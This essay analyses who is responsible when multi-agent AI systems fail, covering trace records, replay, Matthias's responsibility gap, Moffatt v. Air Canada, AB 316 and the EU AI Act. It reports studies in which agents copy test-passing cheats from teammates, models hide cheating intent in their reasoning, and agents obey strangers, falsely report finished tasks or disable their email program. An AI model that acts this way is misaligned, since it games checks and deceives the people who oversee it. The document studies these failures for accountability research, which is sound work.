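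The system's instructions contributed too. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 when that sentence was removed. Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection because the code stayed in the file. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. In one experiment without acceptance labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one cheater's work. With one warning, 12 agents cheated, and with two warnings, only 2 did. In another experiment, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning when the software had already accepted the cheat.

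The model matters as well. When Claude Opus 5.5 could see that a cheat had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Whether a model cheats can therefore depend on both the model and what its teammates have done. If changing either would have prevented the cheat, each has a degree of responsibility of 1. Testing the model on its own would usually miss the problem, and blaming only the first model that cheated would leave the faulty check in place. Vaid recommends that software accept code only after it passes hidden tests.

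Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see six neighbours' work. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. This comparison is weaker evidence because cheating neighbours may have been more common on problems where cheating was easy. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so cheating does not spread in every task.

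All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a swarm of agents in which bad behaviour seems to have spread through a message board, but the agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

Something similar could have happened with order 402. Perhaps subagent 1 copied the phrase "one exception logged" from earlier reports that the orchestrator had accepted. A test of subagent 1 without those reports might show nothing wrong, so an investigator would need to know which reports it had read.

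### What a trace needs to contain

To find out what each component had been told, an investigator needs a record of its inputs as well as its outputs. When Chen and colleagues removed the inputs from their traces, accuracy fell from 66 to 56 percent for identifying the agent responsible for the failure and from 30 to 19 percent for identifying the step. They also estimate that in at least 21 percent of Who&When's cases, developers could not reliably identify the cause from the agents' outputs alone.

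TraceElephant records each model's complete input and output, its tool calls and their results, and the system's configuration. An investigation of order 402 would need some further details:

| Record | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| Each model's full context at every call | Did subagent 1 know that the customer had asked about defects? |
| Reports as sent and as received, with times | Did subagent 1 write "one exception logged", or did software shorten its report? |
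| Search queries, results and the documents opened | Did any component search for the note about the supplier, and did the search return it? |
| Monitor scores, the threshold in force and any alerts | Was the threshold already 0.8 when the monitor gave its score of 0.7? |
| Versions of models, instructions, code and memory files | Were subagents under instructions to keep their reports short that day? |
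| Deletions and summaries, with the text before and after | Did the orchestrator ever have the failed test in its context? |

An investigator needs to know when each report arrived, because a report that arrived after the orchestrator answered could not have influenced the answer. The investigator also needs the version of the memory file that existed at the time, since a process may have rewritten the file later. A note about the supplier's suspension in today's file may not have been there when the customer asked.

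A complete trace still doesn't identify the cause. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that it can become "a precise record attached to the wrong explanation". The table would show what subagent 1 knew when it wrote its report, but not whether the orchestrator would have acted on a better report.

### The proposal for explicit provenance

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, argue that developers should build records of cause and knowledge into a system from the start. They define the causal contribution of a party, such as a company that supplies a component, as

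κ = Pr(harm | the actual run) − Pr(harm | the run without that party's relevant decisions).

Under this approach, a party's responsibility also depends on what a reasonably informed actor in its role should have foreseen. This is meant to stop companies from avoiding responsibility by keeping poor records. Any responsibility that cannot be assigned to individual parties goes to institutions that could have closed the gap, for example through standards or monitoring.

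The formula has the same weakness as the simple test at the start of this section. Suppose different companies supplied the two subagents, and the false reassurance was certain unless both reports were complete. Correcting only one report would not have changed the probability of harm, so κ would be 0 for both companies. If one company had supplied both subagents, correcting its decisions would have prevented the harm, so its κ would be 1. Companies could therefore reduce their measured contribution by dividing the work between them. Chockler and Halpern's method avoids this by giving each incomplete report a degree of 1/2.

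Hu and colleagues also tested monitors that read a run as it happens and estimate the risk that it will fail. On four benchmarks, trained monitors did better than both random guessing and a language model without special training. Hu and colleagues present this as evidence that software can estimate causal contributions during a run. But a sign can predict failure without causing it. In a web-browsing test, one of the warning signs was an error message, which may simply reveal an earlier mistake. The monitors could help engineers stop a run before it does harm, but they would still have to find out why it was going wrong.

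Hu and colleagues argue that lack of trust limits the use of AI agents more than the cost of detailed records does, though they accept that this cost may favour large companies. Storage should be fairly cheap. A run with 30 model calls, each with 50,000 tokens of context, contains 1.5 million tokens, or roughly 6 megabytes of text, and less if software stores only what changed between calls. Analysing traces costs more. Zhang and colleagues' experts needed almost half an hour for each failure. A company can limit this cost by analysing only runs that someone complains about or a monitor flags, but it still has to record every run because it doesn't know in advance which ones it will need to analyse.

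Finding which component caused a failure also requires keeping the records long enough. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip that its model had sent to the Philadelphia police. If it had deleted the logs after 30 days, as Claude Code does by default with subagent transcripts, it might never have found the tip.

Privacy is a more serious objection. Designers often separate components so that none of them has all of a customer's details, but a full trace collects those details in one place. One solution is to store a record's number and version in the trace instead of its contents, and to let investigators open the record only when they need it. Software can also store a hash, a short code calculated from a text, which shows whether anyone has changed the text since. Vaid used hashes for the agents' chat messages. But a hash cannot restore a deleted record, so the supplier would still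 have to keep the test results for batch 17 somewhere secure.

### Replaying a run

The most direct way to test a suspected cause is to change it and run the system again. An engineer could replace subagent 1's report with "batch 17 failed its safety test", leave everything before it unchanged, and see whether the orchestrator still reassures the customer. Chen and colleagues tried this kind of replay, which raised accuracy at finding the decisive step from 30.3 to 33.3 percent but hardly changed accuracy at naming the agent responsible.

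Language models choose their words partly at random, so a single replay proves little. Suppose the orchestrator gives a false reassurance in 14 of 20 replays with the original report and in 10 of 20 with the corrected one. This difference could easily be due to chance. With enough replays, an engineer can learn how much the report usually matters, but may still not know whether it caused the false reassurance in the original run.

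A replay also needs the same model, instructions and data, but a developer may have retired the model or updated the database. The engineer should use stored tool results, because a live replay might send the customer another message. But a better report may lead the orchestrator to make a query it didn't make before, and the trace will have no stored result for it. For order 402, this could happen with the crucial query, whether the order contains batch 17.

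The result also depends on which replacement report is used. Replacing the original with "Batch 17 failed" tests whether the missing fact alone would have prevented the failure, while "Batch 17 failed, so check whether this order contains it" adds an instruction for the orchestrator. If only the longer report prevents the failure, the orchestrator's reasoning was part of the problem.

### Why a model's explanation is weak evidence

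Asking a model why it did something is much easier. If an investigator asks subagent 1 why it left out the batch number, the subagent may answer that its instructions required a short report. This may be true, but the model generates its answer from the text currently in its context. It has no direct record of the calculations that produced the original report, and summarizing the context may have removed the instructions that influenced the report.

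Reasoning that a model wrote during the original run is somewhat better evidence, because the model wrote it before anyone knew the outcome. It can still leave out the real cause. Vaid cites earlier work by Baker and colleagues in which training penalised models for reasoning that revealed cheating. Under strong pressure, the models kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intention.

Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of small models as they processed failure logs. For Qwen 7B, the classifier identified the decisive step in 47.6 percent of short logs, while the model's own answers identified it in at most 14.3 percent. Part of the difference may come from training the classifier on labelled logs, from which it could have learned where errors usually occur. Even so, this appears to be another case in which a model's activations contain useful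 information about a failure but its explanation is wrong.

Agents' explanations of their own behavior are most useful for suggesting what to test. In Vaid's experiments, agents often wrote that they had copied a cheat because the record showed the team accepted it. Vaid checked this by showing agents the same code with different labels, and they copied it much more often when the label was "accepted". An engineer could similarly test subagent 1's explanation by removing the instruction to be brief and counting how often its reports name the failed batch.

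## Which people and organisations answer for the outcome

A component can cause a failure, but it cannot refund a customer, apologise or appear in court. When investigators have traced the false answer about order 402 to two incomplete reports and a question the orchestrator never asked, they still have to decide who should answer for it. That can mean four different things:

| Kind of responsibility | What it concerns | Order 402 |
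|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Who or what helped bring the outcome about | Both subagents, the orchestrator, and the people who wrote their instructions |
| Moral responsibility | Who deserves blame | Depends on what each person knew and could have done |
| Legal liability | Who must pay compensation or a penalty | Probably the supplier |
| Accountability | Who must explain what happened and bear the consequences | The supplier, which has the trace |

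Legal liability and blame can fall on different parties. A company may have to pay for a defect although none of its employees did anything wrong. An engineer who knew that the system's short reports left out failed tests, and did nothing about it, deserves some blame even if no customer was harmed.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines would cause some harms for which nobody could justly take the blame. The argument has six steps:

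1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose among alternatives.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules of behaviour as it works, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict or control each of its actions.
3. Human supervisors often cannot make up for this, because the machine has more information, acts too quickly, or works where no expert is available.
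4. Nobody therefore has enough control over some of the machine's actions to be responsible for them.
5. Society will keep using such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.
6. Harms for which nobody is responsible will therefore become more common.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns from the traffic in an office building. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that nobody could have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation.

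The second premise needs adjusting for language models because their weights usually stay fixed after release. But their memory files change and their wording varies between runs, so nobody could have predicted exactly what subagent 1 would report about batch 17.

The first step is the weakest, because people can be responsible for a kind of harm without foreseeing the particular case. A developer could easily have foreseen that very short reports would sometimes leave out a failed test. Matthias mentions a version of this reply in a footnote, accepting that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly describing their dangers. He treats this as a separate point and adds that there may have been no safer system to sell. A safer system was possible for order 402, because a simple program could have compared the batch numbers.

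Matthias also dismisses statistical predictions, because knowing how most lifts perform does not guarantee that one of them won't go wrong. That is true, but people use such predictions to make decisions about risk. A company that knows its system wrongly reassures 1 customer in 200 can decide whether to release it, and is responsible for that decision.

Strict liability makes a party pay for harm without proof of fault, so it does not rely on the first premise. Many legal systems already apply it to sellers or manufacturers of defective goods. If a part from batch 17 injured someone, the victim might not need to show what any component knew. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Strict liability deals only with compensation and leaves open whether anyone deserves blame.

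Others deny that there is a special problem. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems need not create a gap, and that a gap need not be a bad thing. Matthias's own discussion gives this some support. Accidents with nobody to blame happened long before learning machines, and Matthias gives the example of a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars into a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the cost.

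A gap in blame is most plausible when everyone took reasonable care and a new kind of failure happened anyway. According to The Irish Times (2023), Matthias thought closing the gap meant tackling companies such as Google and Apple. This makes the gap partly a problem of power, since a company may escape responsibility because nobody can make it obey the rules.

### Many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say which of them is responsible for the result. It differs from Matthias's problem, where nobody had enough control, because many people each had a little.

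At the supplier, one engineer may have asked for short reports, another set the alert threshold at 0.8, and a manager approved the system after a demonstration. Each can say that their own decision was reasonable and that somebody else could have prevented the mistake. *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that complex technology makes this worse by making it harder to reconstruct what happened.

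Thompson thought that officials remained personally responsible for what they contributed, unless they had an excuse such as ignorance that was not their fault. He did not limit responsibility to the person at the top or to the organisation as a whole. Several people can each be fully to blame for failing to take a step that would have prevented the harm, just as several causes can each have a degree of responsibility of 1.

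An organisation can also prevent the problem by giving one person the job of checking how the parts fit together. At the supplier, this person would have had to check whether anything compared failed batches with orders. They also need the power to change the system, because without it they could only take the blame for its failures.

### Could the system itself be responsible?

List and Pettit, who defended the idea of group agents, later argued that a group can be responsible for its actions if it faces a choice that matters morally, can judge the options, and controls which one it takes. A composite AI system could arguably meet all three conditions. The orchestrator could either reassure the customer or ask about the exception, a capable model can explain why asking is better, and its output determines what the customer reads.

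However, a system can explain why an option is better without being guided by that judgement. Models sometimes recall a fact and fail to act on it, and most accounts of group belief imply that the supplier's system never believed the order was defective. This objection may not last, because a better system might meet the conditions more convincingly.

The practical objection is harder to answer. Blaming a composite system would change little unless it also changed what people did. The system has no property, so the company that owns it would have to pay any fine. If a court ordered the company to delete the system, the company could start another with the same model and instructions.

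A company could give its AI system money of its own to pay claims. Mukherjee and Chang describe a Roman precedent, in which an enslaved person could trade with a fund the master set aside. Creditors could usually recover only up to the value of the fund, but the master was liable in full for deals he had ordered. A similar fund might settle small claims against AI systems quickly. But if the fund held $10,000 and the system caused $1 million of harm, the victims would lose $990,000 unless they could also sue the company.

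Current law leaves little room for holding AI systems themselves responsible. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against granting AI legal personhood, and the law elsewhere also treats AI systems as property. In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2026) envisages the law treating an agent first as an artefact, then as a minor and later as a responsible individual. For now, Burgess holds the agent's owner ultimately responsible.

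### Air Canada's chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case before the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline tried to avoid responsibility for what its website's chatbot had told a customer. Jake Moffatt booked flights on the site in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. The chatbot said that passengers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied within the 90 days, but did not get the refund.

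Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the claim "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything there. The tribunal also rejected the argument that Moffatt could have found the right policy elsewhere on the website, because customers should not have to check one part of a website against another. It awarded C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

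As with order 402, one part of the system had the correct information while another part gave the answer. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so the tribunal did not have to decide what the chatbot or the airline knew. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that the information was wrong or misleading, that the airline had been careless, and that relying on the information had caused a loss. The supplier's customer could bring the same kind of claim, and no court would have to combine what different components had read.

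This was a small claims decision, so it does not bind other courts, and Air Canada provided no information about how the chatbot worked. The reasoning would probably be the same even if another company had built the chatbot, because the answer appeared on Air Canada's website. The airline could then have tried to recover the money from that company.

The case also shows why a company should be able to explain its system. Moffatt said an employee had quoted a bereavement fare of about C$380 each way. Air Canada was in the best position to know the real fare but gave no evidence of it, so the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure. A supplier that had deleted its system's trace could be at a similar disadvantage.

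Burgess would divide responsibility differently. Under the "Downstream Principle", whoever receives something decides whether to accept it, so the end user has the final responsibility for using a service at all. This works quite well for an orchestrator, which can question a subagent's report, but badly for a customer with no other source of information. The tribunal's decision is fairer in that situation.

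### California's AB 316

California's Civil Code section 1714.46, which Assembly Bill 316 added on 1 January 2026, stops defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the fault of "any other person or entity".

No defendant had yet won with the argument the bill forbids, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), which cited Moffatt's case as an example of an attempt. The analysis quoted a news report that Air Canada "said" its chatbot was a separate legal entity, but that was the tribunal's interpretation of the airline's position. Two industry groups feared that the bill would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The final text largely addresses this concern by listing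 the evidence defendants may still use.

Under AB 316, a victim still has to prove a claim such as negligence before anyone is liable. The law also leaves part of Matthias's problem in place. *AB 316* (2025), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, notes that learning systems can behave in ways their developers cannot foresee, which makes it harder for courts to find fault. A company can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what its AI did, even though it can no longer argue that the AI acted on its own.

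If the supplier runs every component, it cannot pass the blame to subagent 1. If another company provided subagent 1, that company and the supplier can each argue that the other was careless.

### Providers and deployers in the EU

The EU's AI Act gives different duties to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its professional work. A deployer can also acquire a provider's duties, usually by selling another company's system under its own name, modifying it substantially, or putting it to a high-risk use (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*).

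Many of the Act's duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament adopted amendments in June 2026, and the current dates are as follows:

| Rules | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, and related transparency duties | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
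| Remaining high-risk systems, mainly AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | Postponed to August 2028 |

Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, notes that the delay does not change the content of the Annex III duties, which include risk management and human oversight. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only gain time. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the Act will take full effect in 2028.

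A supplier that builds its own customer service system from another company's models would probably be both the system's provider and its deployer. The models' developer would have separate duties, such as giving the supplier technical information. Answering questions about equipment orders is probably not a high-risk use, so the supplier's main duty would be to make clear to customers that they are dealing with an AI. The Act works mainly through regulators and fines, so a customer who wanted compensation would have to rely on other laws, such as those on contracts, negligence or defective products.

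### When components belong to different firms

An orchestrator can now pass work to agents other companies built. In a June 2026 post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Srinivasan argues that current liability rules assume a single agent with an identifiable developer. Suppose company X's agent hands a task to company Y's agent, which calls company Z's, and harm results from how the three interact. No person chose that combination, and the company that deployed the first agent may not know that the other two were involved.

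Srinivasan thinks that older legal doctrines also fit these systems poorly. The rules on component parts assume that a manufacturer chose the parts of its product in advance. Employers answer for employees whose work they authorised, but here nobody authorised the particular chain of agents. Courts can divide liability among several wrongdoers, but only with evidence of what each contributed, and many systems do not record what passes between agents.

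| Rule | One firm runs every component | Components belong to different firms |
|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt* | The firm answers for what its website tells customers | The firm whose website gave the answer probably still answers to the customer |
| AB 316 | The firm cannot blame its AI | No firm can blame the AI, but each can blame another firm |
| EU AI Act | The firm may have the duties of both provider and deployer | Each firm's duties depend on its role, and the Act does not divide compensation among them |

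Srinivasan objects that AB 316 does not specify which of several companies loses the defence. The text seems clear enough, since it covers any defendant who developed, modified or used the AI. It does not say how much each company should pay, but California's general rules partly settle that. Defendants who share fault are usually each liable for all of the victim's financial losses, but only for their own share of losses such as pain and distress.

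Srinivasan wants lawmakers to require a log of every handoff between agents and a verifiable identity for each agent, and to set explicit rules for dividing liability. The rule matters most when one company cannot pay. Suppose a customer loses $50,000, and a court finds the supplier 70 percent at fault and a bankrupt testing company 30 percent. If each company pays only its own share, the customer gets $35,000. If each is liable for the whole loss, the customer can collect all $50,000 from the supplier. Srinivasan also suggests presuming that the orchestrator's developer is mainly responsible unless it can show otherwise. This would give customers an obvious company to sue, but the developer of a general-purpose orchestrator may know much less about the task than the company that deployed it.

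Australia's Gradient Institute approaches the problem through the question of who can prevent a failure. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, distinguish three settings:

| Setting | Who can act | What this would mean for order 402 |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation controls every agent | The supplier can require every report to name failed batches |
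| Federated governance | Several organisations follow agreed rules | The supplier and the testing company must agree on what reports contain |
| Open environment | No central authority | The supplier can check what its own agent accepts, limit its use, or not deploy it |

Reid and colleagues write about preventing failures rather than dividing liability, and they make no policy recommendations. But their distinction helps show where Srinivasan's argument applies. A company that controls all its agents has no good excuse for a missing handoff log. A company whose agent works in an open environment may be unable to get that log, but it chose to send the agent there.

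### One agent that creates many

Mukherjee and Chang propose a graph for tracing responsibility back through AI agents to people and organisations. Its points represent people, organisations and AI agents, but AI agents cannot be liable. Arrows show who influenced whom and how, and each is weighted heavy, moderate or light. The weight depends on whether the conduct promoted a harmful goal, whether the harm was foreseeable, and whether the safeguards were reasonable.

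Mukherjee and Chang give an example in which a user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends in renewable energy. CreatorBot starts several ScraperBots, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user requested nothing unlawful, and nobody can sue the bots. Mukherjee and Chang then suppose that the developer's files contain damaging evidence, and they compare this user with one who misuses the system on purpose.

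| Arrow | Supposed evidence | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Developer to CreatorBot | The developer rewarded fast data collection above legal compliance, ignored warnings from its own tests, and used a blocklist that was easy to get around | Heavy |
| Innocent user to CreatorBot | The user asked for a general report and did not know about the ScraperBots | Light |
| Malicious user to CreatorBot | The user told it to get past a competitor's access restrictions | Heavy |
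| CreatorBot to ScraperBots | CreatorBot's logs warned of probable infringement, but it went ahead because of its objective | Not a separate source of liability: it leads back to the developer's design |

If the user is innocent, responsibility falls on the developer, whose design let CreatorBot start other agents without telling the user. The user's ignorance therefore also counts against the developer. If the user is malicious, both the user and the developer bear heavy responsibility. The user's instruction might relieve the developer of some liability, but the developer may still be partly liable for building a tool that was so easy to misuse.

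The graph works well here because the hypothetical evidence is one-sided. Suppose instead that the developer had tested CreatorBot thoroughly, installed good filters and asked the user to approve each new agent, and some infringement still occurred. Every arrow might then have a low weight, and the graph would not identify anyone who should pay. It may be right that no one is blamed, but the copyright owners would still have lost money. Mukherjee and Chang also leave proof of causation and damages to the ordinary rules.

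If another company had built the ScraperBots, the graph would need a point for that company and an arrow for its design choices. Assigning a weight would require records from both companies, so Srinivasan's demand for logs applies here too.

### Tracing an agent to its owner

Even a complete log is of limited use if nobody knows whose agent sent a message. In *Binding Agent ID*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reject the idea that agents could bear liability themselves and propose tying each agent to a person or organisation. Their prototype checks the owner's biometric data, registers the agent on a blockchain, and produces a mathematical proof that the agent is running the registered code.

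*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways to make agents accountable: watching what they do, giving them public reputations, preventing harmful actions, and tracing an action to a legally responsible party. The paper argues that only tracing gives a victim someone to sue. Tracing requires linking the action to the agent and the agent to its owner.

He and colleagues describe a Chinese national system, planned for launch in the third quarter of 2026, that hides the name of an agent's owner from other businesses. One government agency knows the owner's identity and another knows which agent belongs to which pseudonym, so an authority needs information from both to name the owner. This division of knowledge is deliberate, unlike the one among the supplier's subagents. He and colleagues acknowledge that the protection is conditional, because a state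 that can compel both agencies can identify any owner.

A registered owner may also be a front for someone else, and identifying the owner does not establish who was at fault. In the original case, an identity system would add almost nothing because the customer already knows which company gave the answer. It would be more useful if the supplier's orchestrator had relied on an unknown company's agent for the test results.

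### Owners, providers and strangers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of six agents with email accounts, lasting memory and broad control of their own virtual machines. Over two weeks, 20 researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail. Each agent had an owner, who set it up and could withdraw its permissions, and a provider, which supplied the underlying model. Anyone else was a "non-owner", with no authority over the agent. The researchers saw these roles become confused in practice.

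The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied sometimes obeyed non-owners, disclosed sensitive information, or reported finishing tasks they had not finished. In one case, an agent had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its entire email program to protect a secret, without properly checking that the secret was gone. The owner had given the agent its tools, the provider had trained the model, and a dispute about confidentiality had prompted the action. All three contributed, and Shapira and colleagues treat how to divide responsibility as an open question for lawyers, policymakers and researchers.

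The agents could also rewrite their own operating instructions, so an owner might have to answer for instructions they never wrote. This makes the agents more like Matthias's learning machines than a model with fixed instructions would be. But the owners had chosen to allow this, and had given the agents unrestricted access to system commands. An owner who lets strangers instruct such an agent can foresee that some will misuse it.

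These roles do not exactly match the EU's. Shapira and colleagues call the model's supplier the provider, but under the AI Act the provider of a system may be the company that built it around someone else's model. A contract that makes "the provider" responsible without defining the term could therefore start a dispute about which company that is. The study shows that such failures can happen, but not how often, because the researchers were trying to cause them and much of the software was unreliable.

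### Who answers for order 402

Three parties outside the system could have influenced the answer about order 402:

| Party | What it controlled | What it could have known |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the models | Training, testing and advice to business customers | That short reports often leave out important facts, but not that batch 17 had failed |
| Supplier | Instructions, access to records, the alert threshold, and whether the system could answer safety questions | That the order contained a failed batch, by comparing two of its own records |
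| Customer | Whether to ask, and whether to rely on the answer | Only what the supplier said |

The supplier should answer to the customer. It had the most control, could have found the defect most easily, and chose to let the system give reassurances about safety. Under *Moffatt*'s reasoning, it could not blame a subagent or expect the customer to check the answer elsewhere. AB 316 would also prevent it from arguing in a California court that the AI had acted autonomously.

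The developer's responsibility depends on what it told the supplier. If it warned that subagents' summaries may leave out important details, and the supplier ignored the warning, the developer has a good defence. If the developer advertised the model as suitable for unsupervised safety checks, even though its own tests showed frequent omissions, it should share the liability. The customer would bear some responsibility only if they used the goods despite having a reason for doubt, such as a recall notice.

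Now suppose an outside laboratory runs subagent 1. The supplier still answers to the customer, but it may be able to recover some of the money from the laboratory. If their contract required the laboratory to name every failed batch, reporting "one exception logged" was a breach. If the orchestrator asked only whether testing was finished, the laboratory's agent answered correctly, and the supplier is mostly at fault for asking the wrong question. The supplier would need a record of the exact request to show which of these happened.
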